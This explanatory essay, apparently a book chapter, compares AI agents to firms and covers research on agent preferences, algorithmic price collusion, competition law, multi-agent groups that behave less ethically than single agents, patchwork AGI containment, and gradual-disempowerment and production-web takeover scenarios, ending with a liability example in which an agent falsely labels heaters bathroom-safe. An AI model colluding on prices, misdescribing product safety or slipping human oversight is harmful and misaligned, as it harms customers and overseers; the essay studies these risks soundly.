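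Anthropic's Project Deal bears more directly on markets. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees without human intervention. In some runs, a coin toss decided whether a stronger or a weaker Claude model represented each person. Baronchelli reports that people with the stronger agent earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with the weaker agent and $65 with the stronger one. Agents from the same developer evidently bargained for whoever they represented rather than pooling their interests, which favours counting economic actors by business in ordinary trade.

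Economists predict a limited company's prices even though the company isn't alive. It therefore matters little here that some philosophers deny language models are agents at all because the models do not maintain themselves as living things do.

### Whether their aims are stable

An actor with inconsistent preferences is easy to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €10 for each switch to a supplier it prefers. After three switches, it is back with its original supplier and has lost €30. A firm avoids this by comparing all its options in money.

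In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models make consistent choices between outcomes, and that more capable models are more consistent. But the researchers only asked the models which outcome they preferred, and the answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had each of 20 models from ten providers do the task it chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same job, such as sorting a list alphabetically or inventing metaphors. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two office tasks to begin.

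Among tasks with the same output length, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid those that involved recommending products, making ethical judgments or giving an honest but unwelcome answer. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question typically corresponded to a 97% chance of choosing the more popular one. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Several models also tended to pick the option in a particular position, first or second, and Wang and colleagues removed this bias statistically.

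These preferences are stable but more like an employee's than a firm's, because a firm would choose sorting lists over working on metaphors if sorting paid better. Among the office tasks, the models ranked real estate last and also ranked retail and finance low, which could be a problem for anyone who wants them to run a shop.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They took 100 statements from Mazeika's study and wrote seven versions of each, steadily strengthening the quality that made the outcome attractive. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met that standard across all seven versions.

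| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better when given time to reason. Larger models were not consistently better, since the mid-sized one did best in both columns. The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can fail a whole series. Still, the largest model's 41% failure rate after reasoning is hard to explain by noise alone.

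The two studies' findings on capability differ partly because they compare different models and different kinds of choices. The models that Wang and colleagues tested scored from 12 to 57 on a common index of capability, so very weak ones help to produce the trend. Three recent models from one family need not show any trend. It is also easier to choose consistently between fixed options than across cases where the options vary, and a business faces new cases every day.

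Even consistent preferences may not motivate a model to do better work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices that weren't used to build the ranking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know about the promise compared the entries. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat those written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

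The same models wrote better when the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, winning 76.8% of comparisons. Work whose success would fund something harmful won only 40.5%, so the judges could detect differences. A firm puts in more effort when the reward rises, whereas these models did so when told to. That may suit an owner, but it is a different mechanism, and an economist could not predict one from the other.

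### How well they reason about profit

A profit-maximising firm also has to work out which choice is most profitable. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing on problems involving rivals. In 2025 tests on simpler problems, almost all models did barely better than guessing when they had to find the output or price that maximises profit.

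Those scores are out of date as a measure of ability, since models that write computer-checked proofs can solve a textbook exercise about marginal cost. Applying the reasoning over a simulated year is harder, as Vending-Bench showed. Wang and colleagues also mention 2026 work by Buchanan and Foster, who found that every model they tested avoided risk in economic settings, though to widely varying degrees. In theory, a company whose shareholders also own shares in many other companies should care only about the average return. An agent that turns down gambles that pay off on average would cost those shareholders money, though a bureau with two owners might prefer its caution.

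### Goals as incomplete contracts

An owner who wants the agent to maximise profit has to convey that aim to it. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared this problem to that of incomplete contracts. Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every situation, describing even the foreseeable ones costs too much, and a court cannot verify some of the things the parties care about. The designer of an AI system's reward faces the same three obstacles.

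"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker's contract does not mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom fill the gap in the contract. So the designer needs to give the machine access to sources like these, more than to write a perfect reward.

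The comparison also lets us apply what economists know about bad contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding only the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. If Ana rewards pages per hour, and mistakes show up only when a pump fails, she will get many pages with many mistakes in them. She can be better off with a weaker reward for speed. This is one reason to be wary of training agents hard on a single number such as a bank balance.

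Language models have changed the problem since 2019, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and would usually go around the vase. They fill the gaps in their instructions, but sometimes with the wrong thing, as Claudius did with its discounts. Training a model on one task can also change its behavior on others in ways nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, suggested that someone with marital troubles hire an assassin.

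An agent trying to obey its principal can still misread what the principal wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models a person's description of what they wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked in several ways how much the person would value each option. The resulting valuations were inconsistent. Such small errors matter more when a choice has many aspects. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited population for the best partner. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting just two others face to face than by relying on the AI search.

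Sometimes a principal should not want its agent to maximise profit. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that it helps to send a negotiator who is hard to satisfy. A person's preferences can be adjusted only so far, but a principal can in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences. Suppose a translation costs the bureau €3,000 and is worth €5,000 to the customer, so a deal would create €2,000 of gain. If each side tells its agent to insist on €1,500 of that gain, there is no deal and both lose. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which principals keep choosing tougher agents and destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

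### Whether it matters that an AI owns nothing

One objection to comparing AI agents to firms at all is that an AI, however productive, remains capital and never becomes a capitalist. It has no use for income, so only its owner has a reason to want a profit. At the translation bureau, for example, the profit goes to Ana and Ben, however well the agents translate.

Defenders of the comparison reply that professional managers are not owners either. The chief executive of a large company runs it for shareholders, who keep the profit, and economists still model the company as maximising profit. Even a business without a profit-seeking human owner can act like a firm. A chain of shops owned by a charity has no shareholders to enrich, but it sets prices, bargains with suppliers and closes unprofitable branches much like any other chain.

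The objection is right about income, but it is a weak argument about conduct. A manager and an AI agent both act for somebody else, but a manager has a salary, a reputation and a career, which shareholders use to make the manager care about profit. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that offering a model something it favours does not replace these incentives. Owners of AI agents have to rely on training, instructions and supervision instead.

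Legal ownership may also protect people less than the objection implies. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model in which people own every firm and still end up with nothing.

1. Machines and a fixed supply of electricity produce output, which can become either consumer goods or new machines. Machines last one period, so each has to produce one replacement to keep their number steady.
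2. Software in each machine decides the split. A machine with the parameter h turns its first h units of output into new machines, which inherit its software, and the rest into consumer goods.
3. Occasionally a small error changes h. A machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself spreads, as a fast-breeding variety does in nature.
4. Firms buy and sell machines at market prices. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the over-producers fetch low prices, firms cut back their use, and they die out.
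5. If buyers see only an imperfect signal of what a machine does, the over-producers take over. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines.

For example, suppose H machines produce 10√H units of output and each machine takes one unit to replace. Consumption is therefore 10√H − H, which is highest when H is 25. Output is then 50, of which 25 units replace the machines and 25 go to people. In the stable outcome, there are 100 machines and output doubles to 100, but all of it goes into replacing the machines, so people consume nothing.

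Even a very accurate signal cannot eliminate every faulty machine, because as the fault gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the machine's advantage. Let ε be the extra copies a faulty machine makes. Its advantage in spreading is proportional to ε. The penalty depends on both the chance of noticing the fault and the size of the discount once it is noticed. Both shrink with ε, so the penalty is roughly proportional to ε². Suppose the penalty is 10ε². A machine with ε = 0.2 has an advantage of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.4, so the market eliminates it. A machine with ε = 0.01 has an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.001, so it spreads. If nothing restrained them, machines of this second kind would outnumber the sound ones after about 700 generations, even if they began as one in a thousand. A better signal replaces the 10 with a larger number, but machines with a small enough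 ε still survive.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed a formal model of such fears and suggested two changes to it. Copying could become more expensive as machines multiply, which would make it harder for them to keep reproducing, and people could use a richer set of contracts with the machines. Both changes seem sensible. The model also gives people no way to notice that their shops are running out of goods and act together, through a government or otherwise, before nothing is left.

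Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of machines producing machines. But people still decide how many chips to buy and which model to run, so today's copies don't control any parameter like h. The model is best read as a warning about how well prices can correct faults. Markets discipline a human-run firm because it loses money when it is badly run, but this discipline weakens when the fault is small, hard to see and copies itself.

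### How software learns to keep prices high

Economic theory predicts that firms competing on price for a long time can keep prices high without ever speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose the bureau and its rival each earn €500 a week at a high price. If Ana undercuts slightly, she gets nearly all the customers and earns €1,000 for one week, after which the rival retaliates and neither makes any profit. Let δ be today's value of a euro earned next week. Keeping the price high is worth €500/(1 − δ) to Ana, which is at least as much as the €1,000 from undercutting whenever δ is at least one half. A euro earned next week is worth almost as much as one earned today, so δ is well above one half and the high price can last.

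Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 whether simple software would discover it. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with a score for each price it might set, given the latest prices of both sellers. After each round it updates the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience. The program usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random, and it does this less often over time. Its code does not specify that it has a rival or what cooperation is.

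Calvano and colleagues scored profit by where it fell between the competitive level and the monopoly level. If competition would yield €200 and a monopoly €400, a profit of €360 scores 80%. Pairs of programs typically reached 70 to 90%, and four programs still reached 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This looks very like the retaliation that the theory describes.

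The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made some economists doubt that it would matter in practice. Language models avoid this long learning period because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes, they come already trained and take instructions in plain words. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language-model agents with a short instruction to maximise profit reached prices above the competitive level within a few dozen rounds. Small, harmless-looking changes in the instruction's wording affected how high prices went.

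German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how fast stations changed their prices. In the 2020 version of their study, profit margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but did not rise at stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it.

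Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it would have helped isolated stations too. The delay is also consistent with software that needs time to learn. But the study relied on indirect evidence of which stations used the software, and had no access to its inner workings.

### Whether this is really collusion

Pricing software can produce high prices without a clever strategy. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that tracked each other's prices for a book about flies. The first set its price slightly below the second's, and the second set its price about 27% above the first's, so both prices rose with every round. Baronchelli recounts that the price reached $23,698,655.93. The sellers were not colluding, and the book was unlikely to sell at that price.

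Several economists suspect that faulty learning explains part of the laboratory results. Hadfield and Koh cite Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who found that programs may settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too early, and that forcing them to explore more brings prices down. Winston Dou and colleagues found a related problem in simulated financial trading, where a run of bad luck teaches programs to avoid aggressive trades permanently. In these cases the software misses a profitable price cut or trade, whereas a textbook firm would see the opportunity and pass it up for fear of retaliation. Customers pay too much either way, but more exploration would fix the software's mistake and might do little against deliberate restraint.

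Sellers' AI agents can collude even if, unlike Ana and her competitor, the sellers use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared markets where all sellers used the same model with markets that mixed DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. The tendency to collude varied by model, and mixing models did not in itself reduce it. Only markets in which every seller used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

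In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The more a model pushed prices up, the less it earned. GPT pushed them up most, and the others presumably stayed a little below its price and took its customers. A textbook profit-maximiser would not keep pushing prices up in that position.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar arrangement between large and small models, in which the larger agent sets a high price and the smaller one follows. It also reports that agents respond to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, even one that does not explain how. Q-learning programs cannot take such an instruction. Because agents are sensitive to their prompts, and every company will word its prompt differently, laboratory results are a less certain guide to real markets.

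### Why competition law has trouble with it

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements. The American Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and European Union law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. Under both, a company may watch its rivals' public prices and respond to them on its own. High prices that result from every company doing this are generally lawful.

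The legal line between agreeing on prices and setting them independently works fairly well for people, because several human sellers usually have to talk to keep prices up, and their talks leave evidence such as emails and witnesses. Software can learn to keep prices up without communicating, so it leaves no such evidence. Ana and her rival each told their agents to maximise profit, which is lawful. A judge could still punish the high price itself, but would then have to decide what the competitive price was and tell sellers to ignore their competitors' prices.

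Antitrust cases are easier where something like an agreement exists. When agents negotiate a minimum price by email, as some did in Vending-Bench, a court mainly has to decide whether the agents' words count as their owners'. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had supplied it with confidential data about their own properties. The government could challenge the landlords' contracts with the company. But two sellers can rent the same language model without sharing any data through it.

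Counting the shared model as one actor would make it harder to find an illegal agreement, because an agreement takes at least two parties. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. A single model that sets prices for both Ana and her rival would likewise have no second party to agree with. Counting the two businesses as the actors would supply two parties, but they never communicated.

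Other rules could address this conduct without requiring proof of an agreement. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that an online marketplace can undermine collusion between pricing algorithms by giving more prominence to sellers who cut their prices. This requires a marketplace operator that wants low prices, and petrol stations have no such operator. A regulator could also require sellers to instruct language-model agents not to collude, or test the agents in a simulated market before sellers use them. The instruction is easy to write, but a seller has little to gain from adding it if its rivals already comply, so somebody would have to check the prompts.

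## What safety researchers conclude from the likeness to corporations

Societies use competition law, among other means, to control corporations, which pursue their own goals and can do things no single person can. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what to conclude from this. Some infer that societies can live with powerful AI systems much as they live with large companies. Others think companies already partly escape control and that AI will make this worse.

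### Two readings of one precedent

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that large corporations meet a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. They keep knowledge in databases and in their members' heads, make plans, and spend money to carry them out. They are also distinct from their members, since Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers considered the risk of robots taking over the world very small, and wanted people to work out the rights and responsibilities of the artificial agents they already live with.

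Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is more optimistic. It calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but mostly obey the law and supply things people want. It predicts that companies run by superintelligent machines will do the same, only better, because the machines will be expensive to run and will have to cover their costs. That last reason is weak, because although an AI developer has to please customers to pay for computing power, not every agent it rents out is under the same pressure.

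*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) tests the usual argument for expecting an AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. The argument is roughly that people will build superhuman systems with goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that the systems will then get their way. The premises sound about as plausible with "corporations" in place of "AI systems", yet corporations have not destroyed humanity, so the argument must leave something out.

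The record looks worse if it includes governments. Some have killed millions of their own citizens. The largest are more powerful than any company, which arguably makes them the better precedent for very capable AI. The Edge essay makes an exception for governments too, because they write their own laws.

Kuipers also described a "dystopian view" of today's companies, which cannot vote but can spend heavily to influence voters, and the largest of which negotiate with states as equals. In this view, people would face subjugation rather than extinction, somewhat like dairy cows. Kuipers did not think this was inevitable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping law and public attitudes in its favour. They expect AI to be better than people at pursuing whatever a market rewards, even when it is harmful.

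Both readings fit the facts about companies. Which one applies to AI depends on why companies have been tolerable so far. If the main reason is courts, taxes and competition, these may work on AI-run companies too. But companies also consist of people, act at human speed, cannot copy their staff, and need workers and customers. If those limits are the main reason, past experience with companies is a poor guide to a company without them.

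### People who can refuse

Scherer (2016) points out in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?* that a corporation can act only through people, whereas an autonomous AI system can act without them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly objects to treating AI like a corporation, because a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human managers and shareholders.

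Suppose Ana wants to leave an embarrassing safety warning out of the pump manual. With eight human employees, she needs one to delete it and the others to keep quiet. If each independently has a 10% chance of objecting or telling the manufacturer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. This safeguard is real but unreliable, since tobacco companies had thousands of employees and still hid the dangers of smoking.

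AI agents can refuse too, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. But copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. If eight agents each had a 10% chance of objecting and judged independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 57%, but with copies it stays much closer to 10%. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, warns that such a shared failure looks like confirmation to the people in charge, because every agent has checked the work and agreed.

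Ben can still object, but only if he knows about the warning, and he no longer has eight people who might mention it over lunch.

### Whether groups of agents behave worse

Groups of agents might still behave better than single agents if they caught each other's lapses. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this on 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer is not the most ethical one. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

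In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modelled the clients' problems on large enforcement cases brought by ten American federal agencies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The agents in the group had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern, and emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its proposal. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

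The other two tasks were programming projects that the researchers could score by running the code. In one, agents built a system to recommend 50 news articles and maximise views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more readers. In the other, they wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

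On average, the groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. But when the researchers left out refusals, the gap in the consulting tasks shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from groups gave the groups' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for those from single agents.

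The records of the agents' work suggest two reasons. Because the job was divided, most agents had a narrow task, such as a financial projection, and nobody had told them to think about who might get hurt. Agents with a broad view of the project did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and eventually stopped writing to them. In the programming projects, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. All of this happens in human companies too.

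Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows the group's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

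With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and groups nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, as did the groups' business advantage. The gap persisted for news recommendations, but the newer model made single agents and groups more careful by the same amount, enough that a group running on Opus 4.5 behaved better than a single agent running on Opus 4.1.

OpenAI's models did not show the pattern consistently. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and groups running on GPT-5-mini did worse at business because they could not keep to the email format. The researchers tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without, and the gap for Claude did not depend strongly on which one they used.

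So a developer cannot assume that a group of agents will behave as well as its members do alone, which is a reason to test the whole group before putting it to work. The experiment does not establish that groups are generally worse, since both Claude models are now several generations old and the tasks deliberately set profit against ethics. The finding about narrow tasks is probably the most useful one for Ana and Ben, because they can mention the safety of the pump's users in every agent's instructions, including those of the agent that only checks the glossary.

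### Speed and the limits of teamwork

Large companies do a lot of work at once, but each step takes as long as a person takes. A company has to hold meetings to change its strategy, so regulators, who work at a similar pace, have some chance of keeping up.

Companies are also less superhuman than the optimistic argument assumes, because teamwork helps with some tasks more than others. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one engineer because the work divides into parts, but strategy is hard to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Asking more people for ideas helps, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten independent ideas averages about 123, and the best of a thousand only about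 149. Somebody in charge also has to recognise the best idea. Centuries of living with companies have therefore given people experience with agents that have very broad abilities, but seldom with agents whose plans no person could have thought of.

A company with two people and many agents slows to human speed only where the people have to approve things. If Ana signs off every discount, the bureau can grant perhaps a hundred a day. If a rival lets its agents decide, its customers get an answer in seconds, and Ana will be tempted to let her agents decide too. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that obeying the law may not be enough at such speeds. Billions of agents could each make small, lawful decisions that are harmless individually but add up to a lot of harm, because lawmakers wrote the rules with humans in mind.

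Kuipers notes that most of a human company's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, which limits how much of the company can be copied. This limit doesn't apply to AI agents either, because a company can copy a whole team of them.

### General intelligence as a network

Some researchers at Google DeepMind think AGI may first appear as a network of agents that works something like a company. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI". Each agent lacks some of the abilities a person has, but the agents pass tasks to whichever is best equipped, and together they can do what none could do alone. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, a second extract the figures, a third calculate the trends, and a fourth assign the work and assemble the result.

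Their main reason is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialized models and software that directs each task to one of them. Common technical standards make it easier for agents from different companies to work together. One coordinator can also deal with all the agents directly, without layers of managers.

Such a network might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up the work. The network might also include people, whom agents would hire for narrow jobs while setting the goals themselves.

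These researchers propose several layers of protection in case one fails. Agents would trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check what left it. Developers would still test each agent, and monitoring and regulation would cover the market as a whole. Businesses seem unlikely to accept that much separation, since most of them want agents so that they can deal with real suppliers and customers.

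Events in the year since then support half of the hypothesis. Groups of agents produced some of the most impressive results, such as rewriting the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer could check. But that group consisted of dozens of copies of one strong general model, not a patchwork of cheap specialists, and single models can now handle a much wider range of tasks. Researchers can therefore still learn a lot about what a group can do by testing the best model alone, though they learn less about how the group will behave.

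### Companies that need nobody

Ana and Ben's bureau still needs customers, even though it no longer needs translators. Its main customer makes pumps, and the demand for pumps ultimately comes from people who want running water. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "ascended economy", in which businesses keep trading with each other but no longer serve human demand.

Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time because this is more profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, instead of powering people's cars, the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. In the simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade and grow forever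 without making anything that a person wants.

Alexander also saw the main objection. Some companies sell to people, others sell to those companies, and people ultimately own the shares. A closed loop of companies that traded only with each other would serve no human customers, so nobody would finance one except by accident. He did not expect the future to look like this.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could break the chain of human control over companies. In its scenario, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing can make deals with one another much faster than with anyone else, and they gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from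 outside.

At first people are delighted, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The abundance also makes it hard to prove harm in court. Board members are no longer sure what their companies are doing, and regulators cannot follow the transactions. By the time people agree that the web is not working for them, they depend on it for everything. It keeps expanding and uses up farmland, water and eventually air.

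Critch tells the story three times. In one version, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up. Governments in that version demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, until the stricter ones give in. The ending is the same each time because, under competitive pressure, each role goes to whoever is willing to take it. Correcting one company's AI would therefore not help much, since another company would take its place. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

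Other safety researchers objected that the story depends on an unstated assumption that the AI is badly designed. They argued that no shareholder wants production for its own sake, so a chief executive that really served the shareholders, human or not, would warn them and ask what to do. Critch replied that the boards would already have told their AI to consult them less often, because their rivals had done the same. He thought every board would regret this, but none would risk being the first to slow down. That seems plausible over a few years of rapid change, but less so over decades that end in an oxygen shortage, since even bitter rivals would share an interest in preventing one.

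### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to states and culture. Their scenario needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no plot by AI systems. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
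3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies use their money to change the law.
6. In the end people can no longer command enough resources to affect what happens, and possibly not enough to live on.

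The second step is the least familiar. In the United States, about 60% of national income has long gone to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies supply coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. The comparison is fair, but oil does not always lead governments to ignore their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

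Safety researchers distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. This could happen even while every ordinary economic statistic looked excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. This criticism of the logic is fair, but there has been little sign of an interruption in the past year. Other replies accept the assumption and look for something that would keep people in charge.

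### Ownership, law and customers

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning companies will not stop people from losing power to AI. The simplest argument for the opposite view is that if AI does all the work, wages will fall to nothing but dividends will soar, and shareholders can tell the companies what to make. Millidge compares this with the industrial revolution, when factories earned far more than land and could expand much faster, so industrialists who had started with less soon overtook the landowners. Today's shareholders could likewise find that they do not own the most valuable assets of an AI economy.

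However, landowners who bought railway shares benefited from the growth, and an investor with a good AI adviser could presumably do the same. The argument from ownership is weaker for people who own nothing. Ana and Ben still receive the bureau's profit after replacing their eight translators, who receive none of it.

The second reply relies on law. *How to Count AIs* considers the objection that A-corps, the legal persons it proposes for AI systems, would grow rich at people's expense. It answers that governments can tax A-corps and spend the money on people who lose their jobs. High taxes might even do less damage than they do now, because an AI has no obvious preference for leisure over work. People would also keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

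Kulveit and colleagues think supporting citizens with government payments moves the problem without solving it. Citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their work, and voting would be their only protection at a time when AI companies had a great deal of money to spend on politics. Voting protects people more than this suggests, since politicians still court pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners live among voters who work, and nobody has tried supporting a whole population this way.

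A third reply is that companies won't make everyone poor because they need customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why this may not stop them. Suppose ten companies share a market equally, and one of them saves €80 by automating a task that costs €100 in wages and €20 with AI. The displaced worker finds other work that replaces 30% of the lost income, and workers spend 90% of their income on the ten companies' products. Total sales then fall by 0.9 × 0.7 × €100 = €63, or €6.30 per company. The company that automated still gains because it saved €80, while the other nine each lose €6.30 in sales.

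The owners will spend some of the saving, which helps. To replace the lost sales completely, they would have to spend at least this fraction of it on the same products:

λ(1 − η)w/(w − c)

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of using AI, η is the share of lost income that workers recover, and λ is the share of income they spend on these products. In the example, the fraction is 63/80, or 79%. Rich people usually save more than that allows, and *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that under realistic conditions owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The need for customers therefore does little to restrain any one company, though governments could give people money to spend.

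All three replies work better if AI systems do what their owners want. An owner with a capable and honest AI adviser would learn about the drift early and could support a law against it. This is probably the best reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely than Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it makes the outcome depend heavily on the ordinary problem of building trustworthy AI. Some danger remains, because owners may understand where competition is taking them and still be unable to agree on who should slow down first.

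Governments could check whether economic control has begun to shift from people to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Large companies could report the last two in their annual accounts.

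## Who answers for an AI agent's dealings under present law

When an AI agent orders goods or injures somebody, the law in most places attributes the act to a person or a company. The agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a debt or be sued. Lawyers start from the rule that liability falls on "people and institutions, not machines", as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* puts it. They are less sure who should pay, and whether anybody should when nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

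### One instruction and three parties

Ben subscribes to an online-selling service, gives its agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million, an instruction Mustafa Suleyman proposed as a test. He also forbids any single order above $30,000. The service runs on a model rented from another company. Ben is the user, the service is the deployer, and the company that built the model is the developer.

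The agent finds a factory in Milan and orders 3,000 electric heaters for $45,000. The factory describes the heaters as suitable for dry rooms, but the agent writes "safe for bathrooms" in the listing because bathroom heaters sell faster. A customer named Carla puts one beside her bath. It short-circuits in the steam and burns her and a friend staying with her.

### The order above the limit

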